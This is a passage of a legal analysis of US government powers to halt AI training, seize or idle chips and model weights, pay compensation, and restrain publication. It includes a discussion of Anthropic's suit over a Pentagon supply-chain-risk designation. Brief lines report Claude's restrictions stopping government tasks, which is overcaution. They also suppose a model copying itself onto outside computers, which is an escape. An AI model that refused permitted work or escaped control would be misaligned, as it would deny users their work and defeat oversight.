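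Officials can inspect one company more easily than twenty, so concentration is not necessarily a failure. But secrecy at home does not stop foreigners from making the same discovery. By 1960 private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work on centrifuges. According to the National Security Archive (2015), the United States pressed its allies to classify this work, even though the Commission's chairman had at first doubted the idea. Abdul Qadeer Khan still took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s.

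The objection is strongest if the government issues order E without order B. The developer could then keep using its methods while competitors and outside safety researchers could not study them. In the nuclear cases, the government at least controlled the laboratories that kept working. Here secrecy would protect a private company's lead, so officials would need to place their own inspectors inside the company before making its methods secret.

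## Seizing or idling compute and model weights, and who pays

If the developer refused every voluntary arrangement, the government might try to take control of its chips or weights. People use the word "seizure" for several acts. The government could take permanent ownership of the property. It could use the property temporarily and then return it, which is what order D, the demand for compute, usually means. It could leave the property with the company but require that it stand idle, as order B would. It could also copy the weights or destroy every copy of them.

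The government needs a legal basis to seize or idle compute or model weights, as the Supreme Court showed in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Lawyers call an acquisition or restriction that triggers this duty a taking. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cited this clause in objecting to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to reclaim AI's wealth from the companies. The clause would plainly apply if the government nationalised a developer, but how it applies to a sixty-day order is much less clear.

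### What the statutes still allow

The government has no general peacetime power to take ownership of a company's chips. The Defense Production Act once included such a power, but it lapsed in 1953. A law of October 1940, which has also lapsed, would have worked well alongside export controls because it let the president requisition certain military materials whose export the government had already prohibited or curtailed (U.S. Code, 2000).

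The government can also use ordinary condemnation, the compulsory purchase of property through a court. This can be fast, because an agency can obtain title to land by filing a declaration and depositing its estimate of the price. But Congress must have authorised the purchase, and the general condemnation statutes concern land and buildings. An agency with the right authority might acquire a data-centre building this way. It is doubtful that the purchase would include the chips, which staff can unbolt and move, and even more doubtful that it would include the model weights, which are not land.

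Temporary use has a better legal basis. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (*Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code), the president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. The company must put the order ahead of its others. If it refuses or fails to deliver in time, the president can take immediate possession of the plant and operate it to produce what the government needs. The government must pay fair rent.

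This would be an awkward way to carry out order D. The government would need a military order for "articles or materials", and a safety test looks more like a service. The company could also keep its plant by filling the order. For an order worth more than $25 million, the government must notify two congressional committees and then wait sixty days of continuous session, not counting long recesses. At a recent rental price of $2.95 per chip per hour, the developer's 100,000 American chips would cost about $7 million a day, so an order for four days of the whole cluster would trigger the wait. The section also lets either chamber of Congress block the order by its own vote. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling against such vetoes probably makes that part invalid, but the waiting period might survive.

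A similar law in the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, has no such wait but applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. It covers plants that make arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily do so.

Presidents have used this kind of power to keep plants running. President Roosevelt used a 1940 law, the model for section 18, to seize the plants of two electronics companies because a labour dispute threatened to interrupt their work. That order was at issue in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, 1944). Roosevelt also used the law to put the Navy in charge of a list of other plants to keep them operating. A president who seized a data centre under section 18 to switch it off would be using the power for the opposite purpose.

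The Defense Production Act's allocation power, with the weaknesses already described, is the closest thing to a peacetime statute for ordering companies to idle compute. For copying, a special rule on patents and copyrights applies, section 1498 of Title 28. When the government uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for money but cannot get an order to stop. Officials could therefore use a patented training method immediately and dispute the compensation later.

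Section 1498 would not help officials much with weights. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that a mathematical process produces weights, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents cover only specific inventions, so developers protect weights mainly as trade secrets, which section 1498 does not mention. The section also only limits what an owner can claim after the government has used something, and does not make a company hand over its weights. No statute comparable to section 18 authorises officials to destroy a model.

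### When the government uses the property

The government nearly always has to pay when it uses someone's property itself, even briefly. During the Second World War, it took over part of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors held on a long lease. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the company could recover what a long-term tenant would charge a temporary occupant, rather than the long-term rent for empty space. The company could use its moving costs as evidence of that price. It could also claim for fixtures that the government destroyed, but not for lost profits. Under order D, the developer could therefore ask for the price of a short rental, and perhaps something for moving its own work off the chips, but not for the profits it had hoped to make from the successor model.

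*Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) went further. The Army ran an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the company, which had no other plant, had to stop serving its customers. The Court awarded rent and also allowed a claim for any lasting damage to the company's customer routes. If the government temporarily seized chips that a developer used to run its public products, the developer could make a similar claim for customers who left.

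The government cannot avoid payment by leaving the company's managers in charge. In 1943 it took formal possession of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike, and the owners' staff mostly kept running them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) that this was a taking and that the government owed the operating losses its control caused. A government that took charge of the developer's data centres while the usual engineers kept working would be in much the same position.

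Two recent cases strengthened the rule. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that requiring raisin growers to surrender part of their crop was a taking, and that movable goods, which would include chips, have the same protection as land against physical seizure. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that California had taken property by giving union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The government could therefore owe compensation if officials entered a data centre every day to use its machines, even if they did not occupy it full time. The Court made exceptions for lawful searches and many safety inspections, so visits to verify the reports under order A would be easier to defend.

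Lawyers call these per se rules, under which a certain kind of act counts as a taking no matter how small the loss. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, notes the common view that owners tend to win under such rules and that the government does much better when courts weigh the circumstances of each case. It adds that courts have also rejected many kinds of claim outright.

### The gold mines ordered shut in 1942

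The closest precedent for order B is the closure of American gold mines during World War II. In 1942 the United States was short of copper, mining machinery and skilled miners, and officials hoped that closing the gold mines would send miners to the copper mines. On October 8, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which required gold mines it considered nonessential to begin closing at once. They could not break new ore after seven days, and after sixty days they could do only the minimum work needed to keep buildings, equipment and tunnels safe. The order exempted small mines, allowed appeals for exceptional hardship, and let owners use their mills and machine shops for high-priority war work. It lasted until June 30, 1945.

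Few of the gold miners went to the copper mines. The owners sued for compensation and won in the Court of Claims, but lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The majority stressed that the government had not occupied or used the mines and did not need them or their gold. The government had wanted only to stop the mines from using equipment and labour. The Court accepted that a restriction can sometimes go far enough to be a taking, but said it had been reluctant to find one in wartime, when people lose lives and freedom without compensation. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that a complete shutdown amounted to a temporary taking.

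The developer in the test case can point to several differences between its case and that of the gold mines. The country is not fighting a world war. L-208 covered an industry, while order B singles out one company. L-208 was meant to free scarce resources for better uses, whereas order B would stop the research because of what it might produce. This last difference may help the government on compensation, because courts have long let it stop dangerous uses of property without paying, but it would need good evidence of the danger.

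The case also supports the refusal to pay more strongly than it supports the legality of a halt. When the lower court, the U.S. Court of Claims, decided *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, Chief Judge Jones dissented in the government's favour but conceded that the wartime statute had not authorised officials to close the mines directly. He thought the bans on using critical materials were valid and that these bans would have closed the mines anyway. Officials drafting order B might therefore restrict the use of chips rather than order a laboratory to close, though this would help only if the statute behind the order covered the restriction. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is a court order stopping it, rather than compensation. A judge could therefore lift an unlawful halt even if the government owed nothing for a lawful one.

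### Restrictions in peacetime

In peacetime, courts usually judge restrictions by a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Judges consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's act resembled an ordinary seizure. Musser calls the meaning of the last factor "often mysterious". In *Penn Central*, New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it, and the Court found no taking because the owner could still use the station profitably.

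Temporary bans come under the same test. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan. The landowners argued they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court replied that judges must consider a property's value over its whole life, and that a temporary ban does not remove all of it. But it added that bans longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

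A sixty-day version of order B looks fairly safe by this standard. If an AI chip is useful for four years, sixty days is about 4% of its life, though an early month is probably worth more than a late one. The government had also marked the dangerous level in advance, so the developer could hardly claim it never expected a restriction. Its best argument would be fairness, because the Court has often said that the Constitution protects a few owners from bearing costs that the public should bear, and here one company would bear all of them.

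The wording of the halt affects how much the developer loses. In principle, order B would leave the company free to rent its idle chips to someone else. Fortune (2026) reports that two contracts to rent out spare computing capacity could earn SpaceX about $26 billion a year, more than its revenue the year before. Permission to rent would weaken the developer's claim. L-208 gave gold mines a similar permission, to use their machine shops for war work. But the rented chips might speed up a rival's research. If officials wanted the data centres shut down instead, their case would be slightly harder to win.

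### What sixty days of chips would cost

If the government borrowed all 100,000 American chips for sixty days, it would take 144 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 60). The standard measure of compensation is market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $2.95 an hour on November 28 for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. At that rate the government would owe about $425 million. Borrowing 30,000 chips for safety tests over the same period would cost about $127 million.

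The bill depends heavily on the type of chip and which price is used. For the newer B200, EconoTimes gives $9.52 an hour, while SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $3.68. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the H200's price rose by nearly 15% in a single week. But prices can differ even within the same month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows that the H100's advertised price was $3.53 an hour when customers were paying $2.74.

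SpaceX's contracts are closer in scale to the test case. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, and Google $920 million a month for about 110,000. If the chips are available all the time, those prices come to about $5.27 and $11.46 per chip-hour.

| Basis for the price | Per chip-hour | 100,000 chips for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, EconoTimes | $2.95 | $425 million |
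| B200, SemiAnalysis | $3.68 | $530 million |
| Anthropic's contract, Fortune | $5.27 | $759 million |
| B200, EconoTimes | $9.52 | $1.37 billion |
| Google's contract, Fortune | $11.46 | $1.65 billion |

Neither contract is a perfect comparison. Google's runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and includes processors, memory and other components, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Willison (2026). Under the General Motors rule, the developer could argue that a sixty-day rental should cost more per hour than a contract lasting years. It could also point out that almost nobody could find 100,000 chips at short notice. The government could reply that the high prices reflect a shortage. There would be no exchange price to settle the matter unless futures on chip rentals had begun trading,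 and Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that regulatory delays had upset plans to launch them in early October.

If the government instead ordered the same chips to stand idle for the same sixty days, it might owe nothing, even though the company would lose about as much. When the government borrows the chips, it gets something of value, and courts are much readier to make it pay for what it gets than for what the owner loses. This makes some sense, because having to pay for every costly restriction would make ordinary regulation very expensive. But it gives officials a bad incentive. Officials with tight budgets might prefer to shut down the cluster, even if its chips would be more useful for testing whether the model is dangerous.

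The incentive is weaker than it looks, because awards against the United States normally come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for paying them, rather than from the budget of the agency that gave the order. Payment can also take years. The first gold-mine owner sued in 1950, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide the issue until 1958. A developer that won such a case would be paid long after the sixty days had ended.

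Officials also could not safely avoid compensation by calling a seizure a halt. In *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*, another opinion in the gold-mine litigation, the U.S. Court of Claims discussed an earlier wartime case in which the government had frozen silk in its owners' hands until it was ready to requisition it. The court in that case held that the freeze itself was a taking. The Supreme Court later reversed the gold-mine judgment, but the reasoning of the silk case still makes sense. If officials idled the developer's chips to keep them available for a state-run project, the government would probably owe rent from the first day.

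### Why weights are harder to price

The leading developers do not sell the weights of their best models, so there are no comparable sales. When no market price exists, courts look for other evidence, but Justia's *Just Compensation* explains that they exclude an owner's speculative schemes. The cost of training the model is one possible measure, though a judge could find it too low because a rival might pay far more. Expected profits would give a much larger figure, but the model in the test case has never earned anything, so a judge could find that figure too speculative.

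Copying model weights creates another difficulty because, unlike with a seized chip, the company still has its own copy and loses only the ability to keep others from having one. The Supreme Court recognised that kind of loss in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data about its pesticides, which the agency could use to assess competitors' products. According to Musser, the Court held that trade secrets are private property and that the government owed compensation for data submitted while the law promised secrecy.

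The cost of copying the weights would depend on what officials did with the copy. If they kept it in a secure laboratory and used it only for safety tests, the developer might lose almost nothing, though even limited access carries some risk of distillation. If they gave it to a rival or a state-run project, the developer could lose most of its lead. Publication would probably be the most expensive. In a case about tobacco companies' secret formulas, one appeals judge thought that forced publication destroys the property completely. The Monsanto ruling also matters for order A, because a developer could cite the Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule if the government later shared the developer's records.

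The trade-secret ruling does not necessarily protect a company's patents. Feldman (2023) notes that several recent scholars consider patents private property for this purpose, but Musser cites rulings from 2006 and 2018 that suggest otherwise. An AI developer with few patents would lose little if patents are not protected, and may be better protected because it kept its methods secret.

The government's own orders could also lower the price. If officials used order B to ban all use of the model and took the weights a month later, they could argue that a model nobody may run has little market value. The Court accepted a similar argument when it limited owners of cured pork and black pepper to the ceiling prices the government had set during the war. The developer could reply that those ceilings applied to everyone who sold the goods, while order B would affect only its model. Courts also generally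 disregard a fall in value caused by the project for which the government takes the property. The developer's reply seems strong if officials planned from the start to take the weights, and weaker if they decided to do so only after tests showed the model was dangerous.

Order C avoids most of this because the developer can keep and use the weights but can't copy or transfer them. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court found no taking when the government banned the sale of eagle feathers that traders already owned, because the traders could still keep them. A company that never intended to sell its weights would have a weaker claim than the traders. Its claim would be stronger if it could show that it needed a copy at a second site in case of fire or equipment failure, but officials could remove that complaint by allowing a sealed backup.

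Officials who wanted their own copy of the weights could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance on how to set the price. The pesticide law in Monsanto sent disputes over price to arbitration, and the Court accepted this. Musser recommends similar procedures for AI laws that reveal trade secrets, partly because they make judges less likely to strike down the whole law. An arbitrator would still have to value the model, but a dispute over price would be less likely to delay the government's access.

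### Destroying a model

The government has sometimes destroyed property without paying. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up the oil companies' terminals there so that the enemy could not use them. The government paid for the companies' fuel and transport equipment, but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld that refusal in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), treating the loss as a consequence of war. Under an old rule, officials also owe the owner nothing if they pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading.

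Musser suggests that emergency exceptions like these might cover some demands for information about AI. They would cover destroying a model's weights if the model were already copying itself onto outside computers and deletion could stop it. They fit the test case poorly, because nothing has escaped and the government has only a warning. Deletion would also be hard to justify when officials could instead disconnect the storage and lock it away, which would preserve the company's property in case the warning turned out to be wrong.

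## What American courts would allow

A developer that received order B, the halt, would probably ask a judge to cancel it long before asking for compensation. Its lawyers would begin with the 1952 steel seizure case, the leading case on what a president can do without Congress.

### The steel mills and Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman feared that it would interrupt weapons production, so hours before it was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' managers stayed in their posts under government direction. Truman cited no particular statute, and his lawyers relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief.

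In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to order a seizure must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. The Selective Service Act and a part of the Defense Production Act that expired the next year did allow seizures. The government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called the Defense Production Act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

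Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories. Presidents have the most power when Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, they act in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where whether the act is lawful may depend on events. They have the least power when they act against the will of Congress, and courts then uphold the act only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

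### Where a halt would fall

Officials would argue that Congress had authorised order B, most likely through the Defense Production Act's allocation power. If a judge agreed, the developer would be unlikely to win as the steel companies did. If the judge decided that the allocation power does not cover idling a data centre, the outcome would depend on how the judge interpreted Congress's silence.

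The developer would argue that Congress had refused to grant the power. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, required a foreign interest for economic sanctions, and allowed control of wire networks only in war or under threat of war. The government could reply that Congress set those limits for other problems and has never voted on stopping AI research, whereas in 1947 it specifically debated plant seizures. The government seems to have the better argument on order B, which would probably fall in the zone of twilight. A permanent seizure of the chips looks more like the steel case, because Congress has written seizure statutes with detailed conditions.

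Even in the zone of twilight, the president needs some constitutional power to act. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, accepting that presidents can respond to a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. This power would probably justify disconnecting a model that was attacking power grids. But the test case involves no attack, and in Youngstown the Court refused to extend the commander in chief's authority to factories at home even during a war.

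### Clear authority and independent judges

A broadly worded statute might not be enough if a judge applied the major questions doctrine, which three justices used in the tariff case to demand clear authority. During the pandemic, health officials banned evictions under a 1944 law that let them make the rules they judged necessary to stop diseases spreading between states. They argued that evicted tenants would spread COVID-19. In August 2021 the Supreme Court sided with the landlords who challenged the ban, even though the law's wording was broad and the emergency was real. The Court noted that the law's examples were measures such as fumigation, that no earlier rule under it had approached this scale, and that the ban covered at least 80% of the country.

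The developer would make the same points about allocation, which officials have never used to stop research. It could add that the government's reading has no obvious limit, because it would let a president close any laboratory whose work seemed dangerous. The government would reply that a sixty-day order to one company is minor compared with a national eviction ban. It could also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh's 2025 observation that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The tariff ruling does not settle that point, because its discussion of the doctrine lacked a majority. The doctrine would probably apply to an indefinite halt across the industry but not to a short order against one developer.

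*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts would treat a licensing system for advanced AI and a scheme for classifying AI research, and concludes that the doctrine will require Congress to pass new legislation. That is persuasive for permanent, industry-wide systems, but it doesn't follow that every emergency order needs a new law.

Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A judge would now decide independently what "allocate" and "facilities" mean in the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department's broad rules on allocation would carry less weight. The government would answer that *Loper Bright* left room for statutes that expressly give officials discretion, as the Act does. A judge might therefore decide without deference whether allocation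 includes idling chips, then defer to officials on whether idling them was necessary.

### Procedure and notice

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments. It exempts military and foreign-affairs functions, and agencies can skip the comments for good cause, such as an emergency. An order addressed to one company usually isn't a rule, so officials could issue order B without a comment period unless the statute behind it required one. A judge could still cancel the order as "arbitrary" if officials ignored important evidence or gave reasons that contradicted the evidence.

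The government has two ways to avoid even that review. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not cover the president, so a company challenging an order that Trump signed personally would have to argue that he had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. Congress also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including the part on judicial review, so an export-control letter is harder to challenge than an allocation order.

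No statute can remove the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes its liberty or property. Judges weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake under the procedure used, and the government's need for speed. Officials can act first if waiting would defeat the purpose, as when they freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Order C, which keeps the weights in place, fits that exception well because someone could copy the weights before a hearing. The urgency of order B depends on how fast the successor is improving, and the company holds most of the evidence about that. Giving the company even two days to reply in writing would reduce the risk of a mistake and make the order easier to defend.

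### Orders against publication

The First Amendment would matter most for order E, which would keep the research methods unpublished. Courts call an order that forbids speech in advance a prior restraint, and presume it is unconstitutional. In June 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat that phrase as the standard a scheme for classifying AI research would have to meet.

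The government's best precedent for blocking publication is the hydrogen bomb case of 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how the bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren acknowledged that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He barred publication while the case continued. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision.

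Order E would resemble that case if the research paper could help a rival reach a dangerous level of automation months earlier. But Warren relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act's provision for court orders against disclosure, and no similar law covers AI. The harm would also be harder to prove, because readers would need many chips and some time to use the method, so a judge might doubt that the danger was immediate. The developer might not object to order E, so a more likely challenger would be a departing employee or an academic who had found the same method.

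### Whether training a model is speech

The closest rulings concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, which the government treated as a weapon requiring an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, because cryptographers use such code to exchange ideas. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the 1999 ruling is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but added that judges should consider what the code can do. A third court applied that approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), upholding a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban was aimed at the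 program's function.

From these cases, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code and read the Bernstein ruling as denying it protection, but the Bernstein panel left that question open. The judges in Corley remarked that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English, so an unreadable format doesn't by itself rule out protection. The conclusion about weights is plausible because they convey very little to a human reader, but it is less certain than Mark and Scher suggest.

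The difference may not matter much in practice. When the government restricts something for reasons unrelated to its message, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the restriction to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used this standard in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, accepted that Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on about 170 million Americans, and gave considerable weight to officials' predictions about the danger. They stressed that their ruling was narrow. Congress had passed that law after long study, and the threat came from a foreign adversary, so the ruling would give less support to a hurried domestic order.

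A training run looks more like conduct than speech, because it is a long calculation on private machines with no audience. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. A halt based on what a model might do would have a similar justification.

The developer could answer that it expresses its values through training. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a written constitution of principles, so banning that training might prevent the company from creating something expressive. The developer could also argue that its researchers have a right to read what the existing model writes. Mark and Scher consider AI text protected when people use a model as a tool for their own speech, but doubt that the model itself has speech rights. These arguments would be stronger against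 an order that dictated a model's opinions. Order B would leave staff free to discuss and write about their research, so a court would probably reject a free-speech challenge to it if the evidence of danger was good.

### The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic

That would change if officials stopped a company because of what it had said. This was the central dispute in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which is the best recent evidence of how judges treat a national-security order against an AI developer.

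On February 27, 2026, the day after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Challenges to designations under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed separate suits there and in California on March 9.

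On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and given it a top-secret clearance, and had not called it a risk until the dispute became public. The memorandum justifying the decision to designate Anthropic a risk described the company as behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that the company was essential to national security. A day after the designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

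Lin also found a due process violation. The Pentagon's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it cannot access models after the Pentagon installs them. Anthropic could have corrected this mistake if officials had asked. Lin held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract, and that officials had not seriously considered milder measures. But Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, the claim closest to the steel companies' argument.

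On September 25, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 law. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive and that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, even if it cannot access the old ones. They accepted that notice came after the exclusion because the Pentagon had needed to move quickly. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition.

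In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception, not a supplier's honest insistence on its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had indicated in its wording which threats it had in mind.

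The two courts disagreed most sharply over retaliation. In passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals majority relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Judge Lin asked whether the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and found that the government had not proved it would have. The timeline fits both views, because Anthropic refused in a public statement. Lin's other evidence, especially the memorandum's complaints about the press, makes retaliation hard to dismiss. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals case, objects that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from an essential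 supplier.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

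Neither statute would authorise order B, since both concern what the government and its contractors buy. Judges give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Lin refused to apply the more lenient standard for contractors' speech, partly because the ban on all business with military contractors went far beyond the government's own purchases. A halt to private research would be entirely regulatory. Officials could still threaten a developer with exclusion if it refused to pause, and the appeals ruling makes that threat more credible. They would be wise to record their evidence and consider milder measures first, and to avoid attacking the company's opinions on social media.

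### How quickly a judge could act

A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes after hearing only one side. It normally lasts up to fourteen days. A preliminary injunction can then suspend the government's order until the case ends. To get one, the developer must show that it is likely to win, that it faces harm money could not repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour an injunction.

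Even a clear legal victory can come late. In 1952 one judge refused to pause the steel seizure the day after it began. Another ordered the government to give up the mills on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful on June 2, 55 days after it began.

Anthropic's two cases moved at different speeds. Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference during a military conflict. The court expedited the case but issued its final ruling 200 days after the suit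 began.

In the test case, many judges would probably leave order B in force for the first few days, because wrongly lifting it could do more lasting harm than wrongly keeping it. That reasoning weakens each week, because the company's losses keep growing and the government should have better evidence.

Judges also tend to defer to officials' predictions about national security, though they need not accept them. At the argument in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box". A government relying on ambiguous measurements could cite AI's unpredictability as a reason for caution. The developer would answer that if uncertainty were enough, officials could stop any advanced model.

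Secret evidence would further strengthen the government's position. Some laws, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, let officials show classified material to the judge without showing it to the company. Judges often defer to the government when this material concerns spies or foreign military plans, because they have little means of checking it. But due process generally entitles the company to the unclassified evidence, and the Supreme Court decided the TikTok case on the public record alone. Most of the evidence about automated research would come from the developer's own computers, so the government would have less to hide from the company unless it relied on intelligence about a planned theft or on its own classified tests of the model.

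A short order might also expire before any court decides whether it was lawful, as happened with the June export controls. Judges normally dismiss a case as moot once a ruling can no longer help the challenger. They make an exception if such orders are always too brief for full review and the same company is likely to face another. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court also let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. If a government kept issuing two-week halts, a court would therefore probably rule on them eventually. A court might never rule on a single halt, although the developer could still sue for compensation if it had a takings claim.

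### Requiring a licence before training

A licensing law would avoid some of these problems, because developers would need permission before they began training. Mark and Scher propose modelling it on the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Developers would have to make a case that their models were safe, and regulators could withhold permission to train them, release their weights or offer them to customers. Mark and Scher expect such a law to survive a constitutional challenge and consider slow administrative procedure the largest obstacle.

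The paper is probably right that courts would accept licensing, but it underestimates the due process problem, which it calls negligible. It analyzes the issue under the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains the states, although the Fifth Amendment governs federal action. The requirements are similar, so that error matters less than Lin's finding that federal officials had violated them. Mark and Scher were considering a permanent system with regular hearings, though, rather than a sudden exclusion. They also advise legislators to define when a company becomes entitled to develop a model. That advice matters because courts usually require more protection for a company that already has permission than for one applying for it.

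A licensing law would also need strict deadlines if courts treated any part of training or release as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films before anyone could show them. The Court held that censors must decide quickly and that, to ban a film, they must go to court and prove their case. A law that let an AI regulator leave an application unanswered for a year could be struck down for the same reason.

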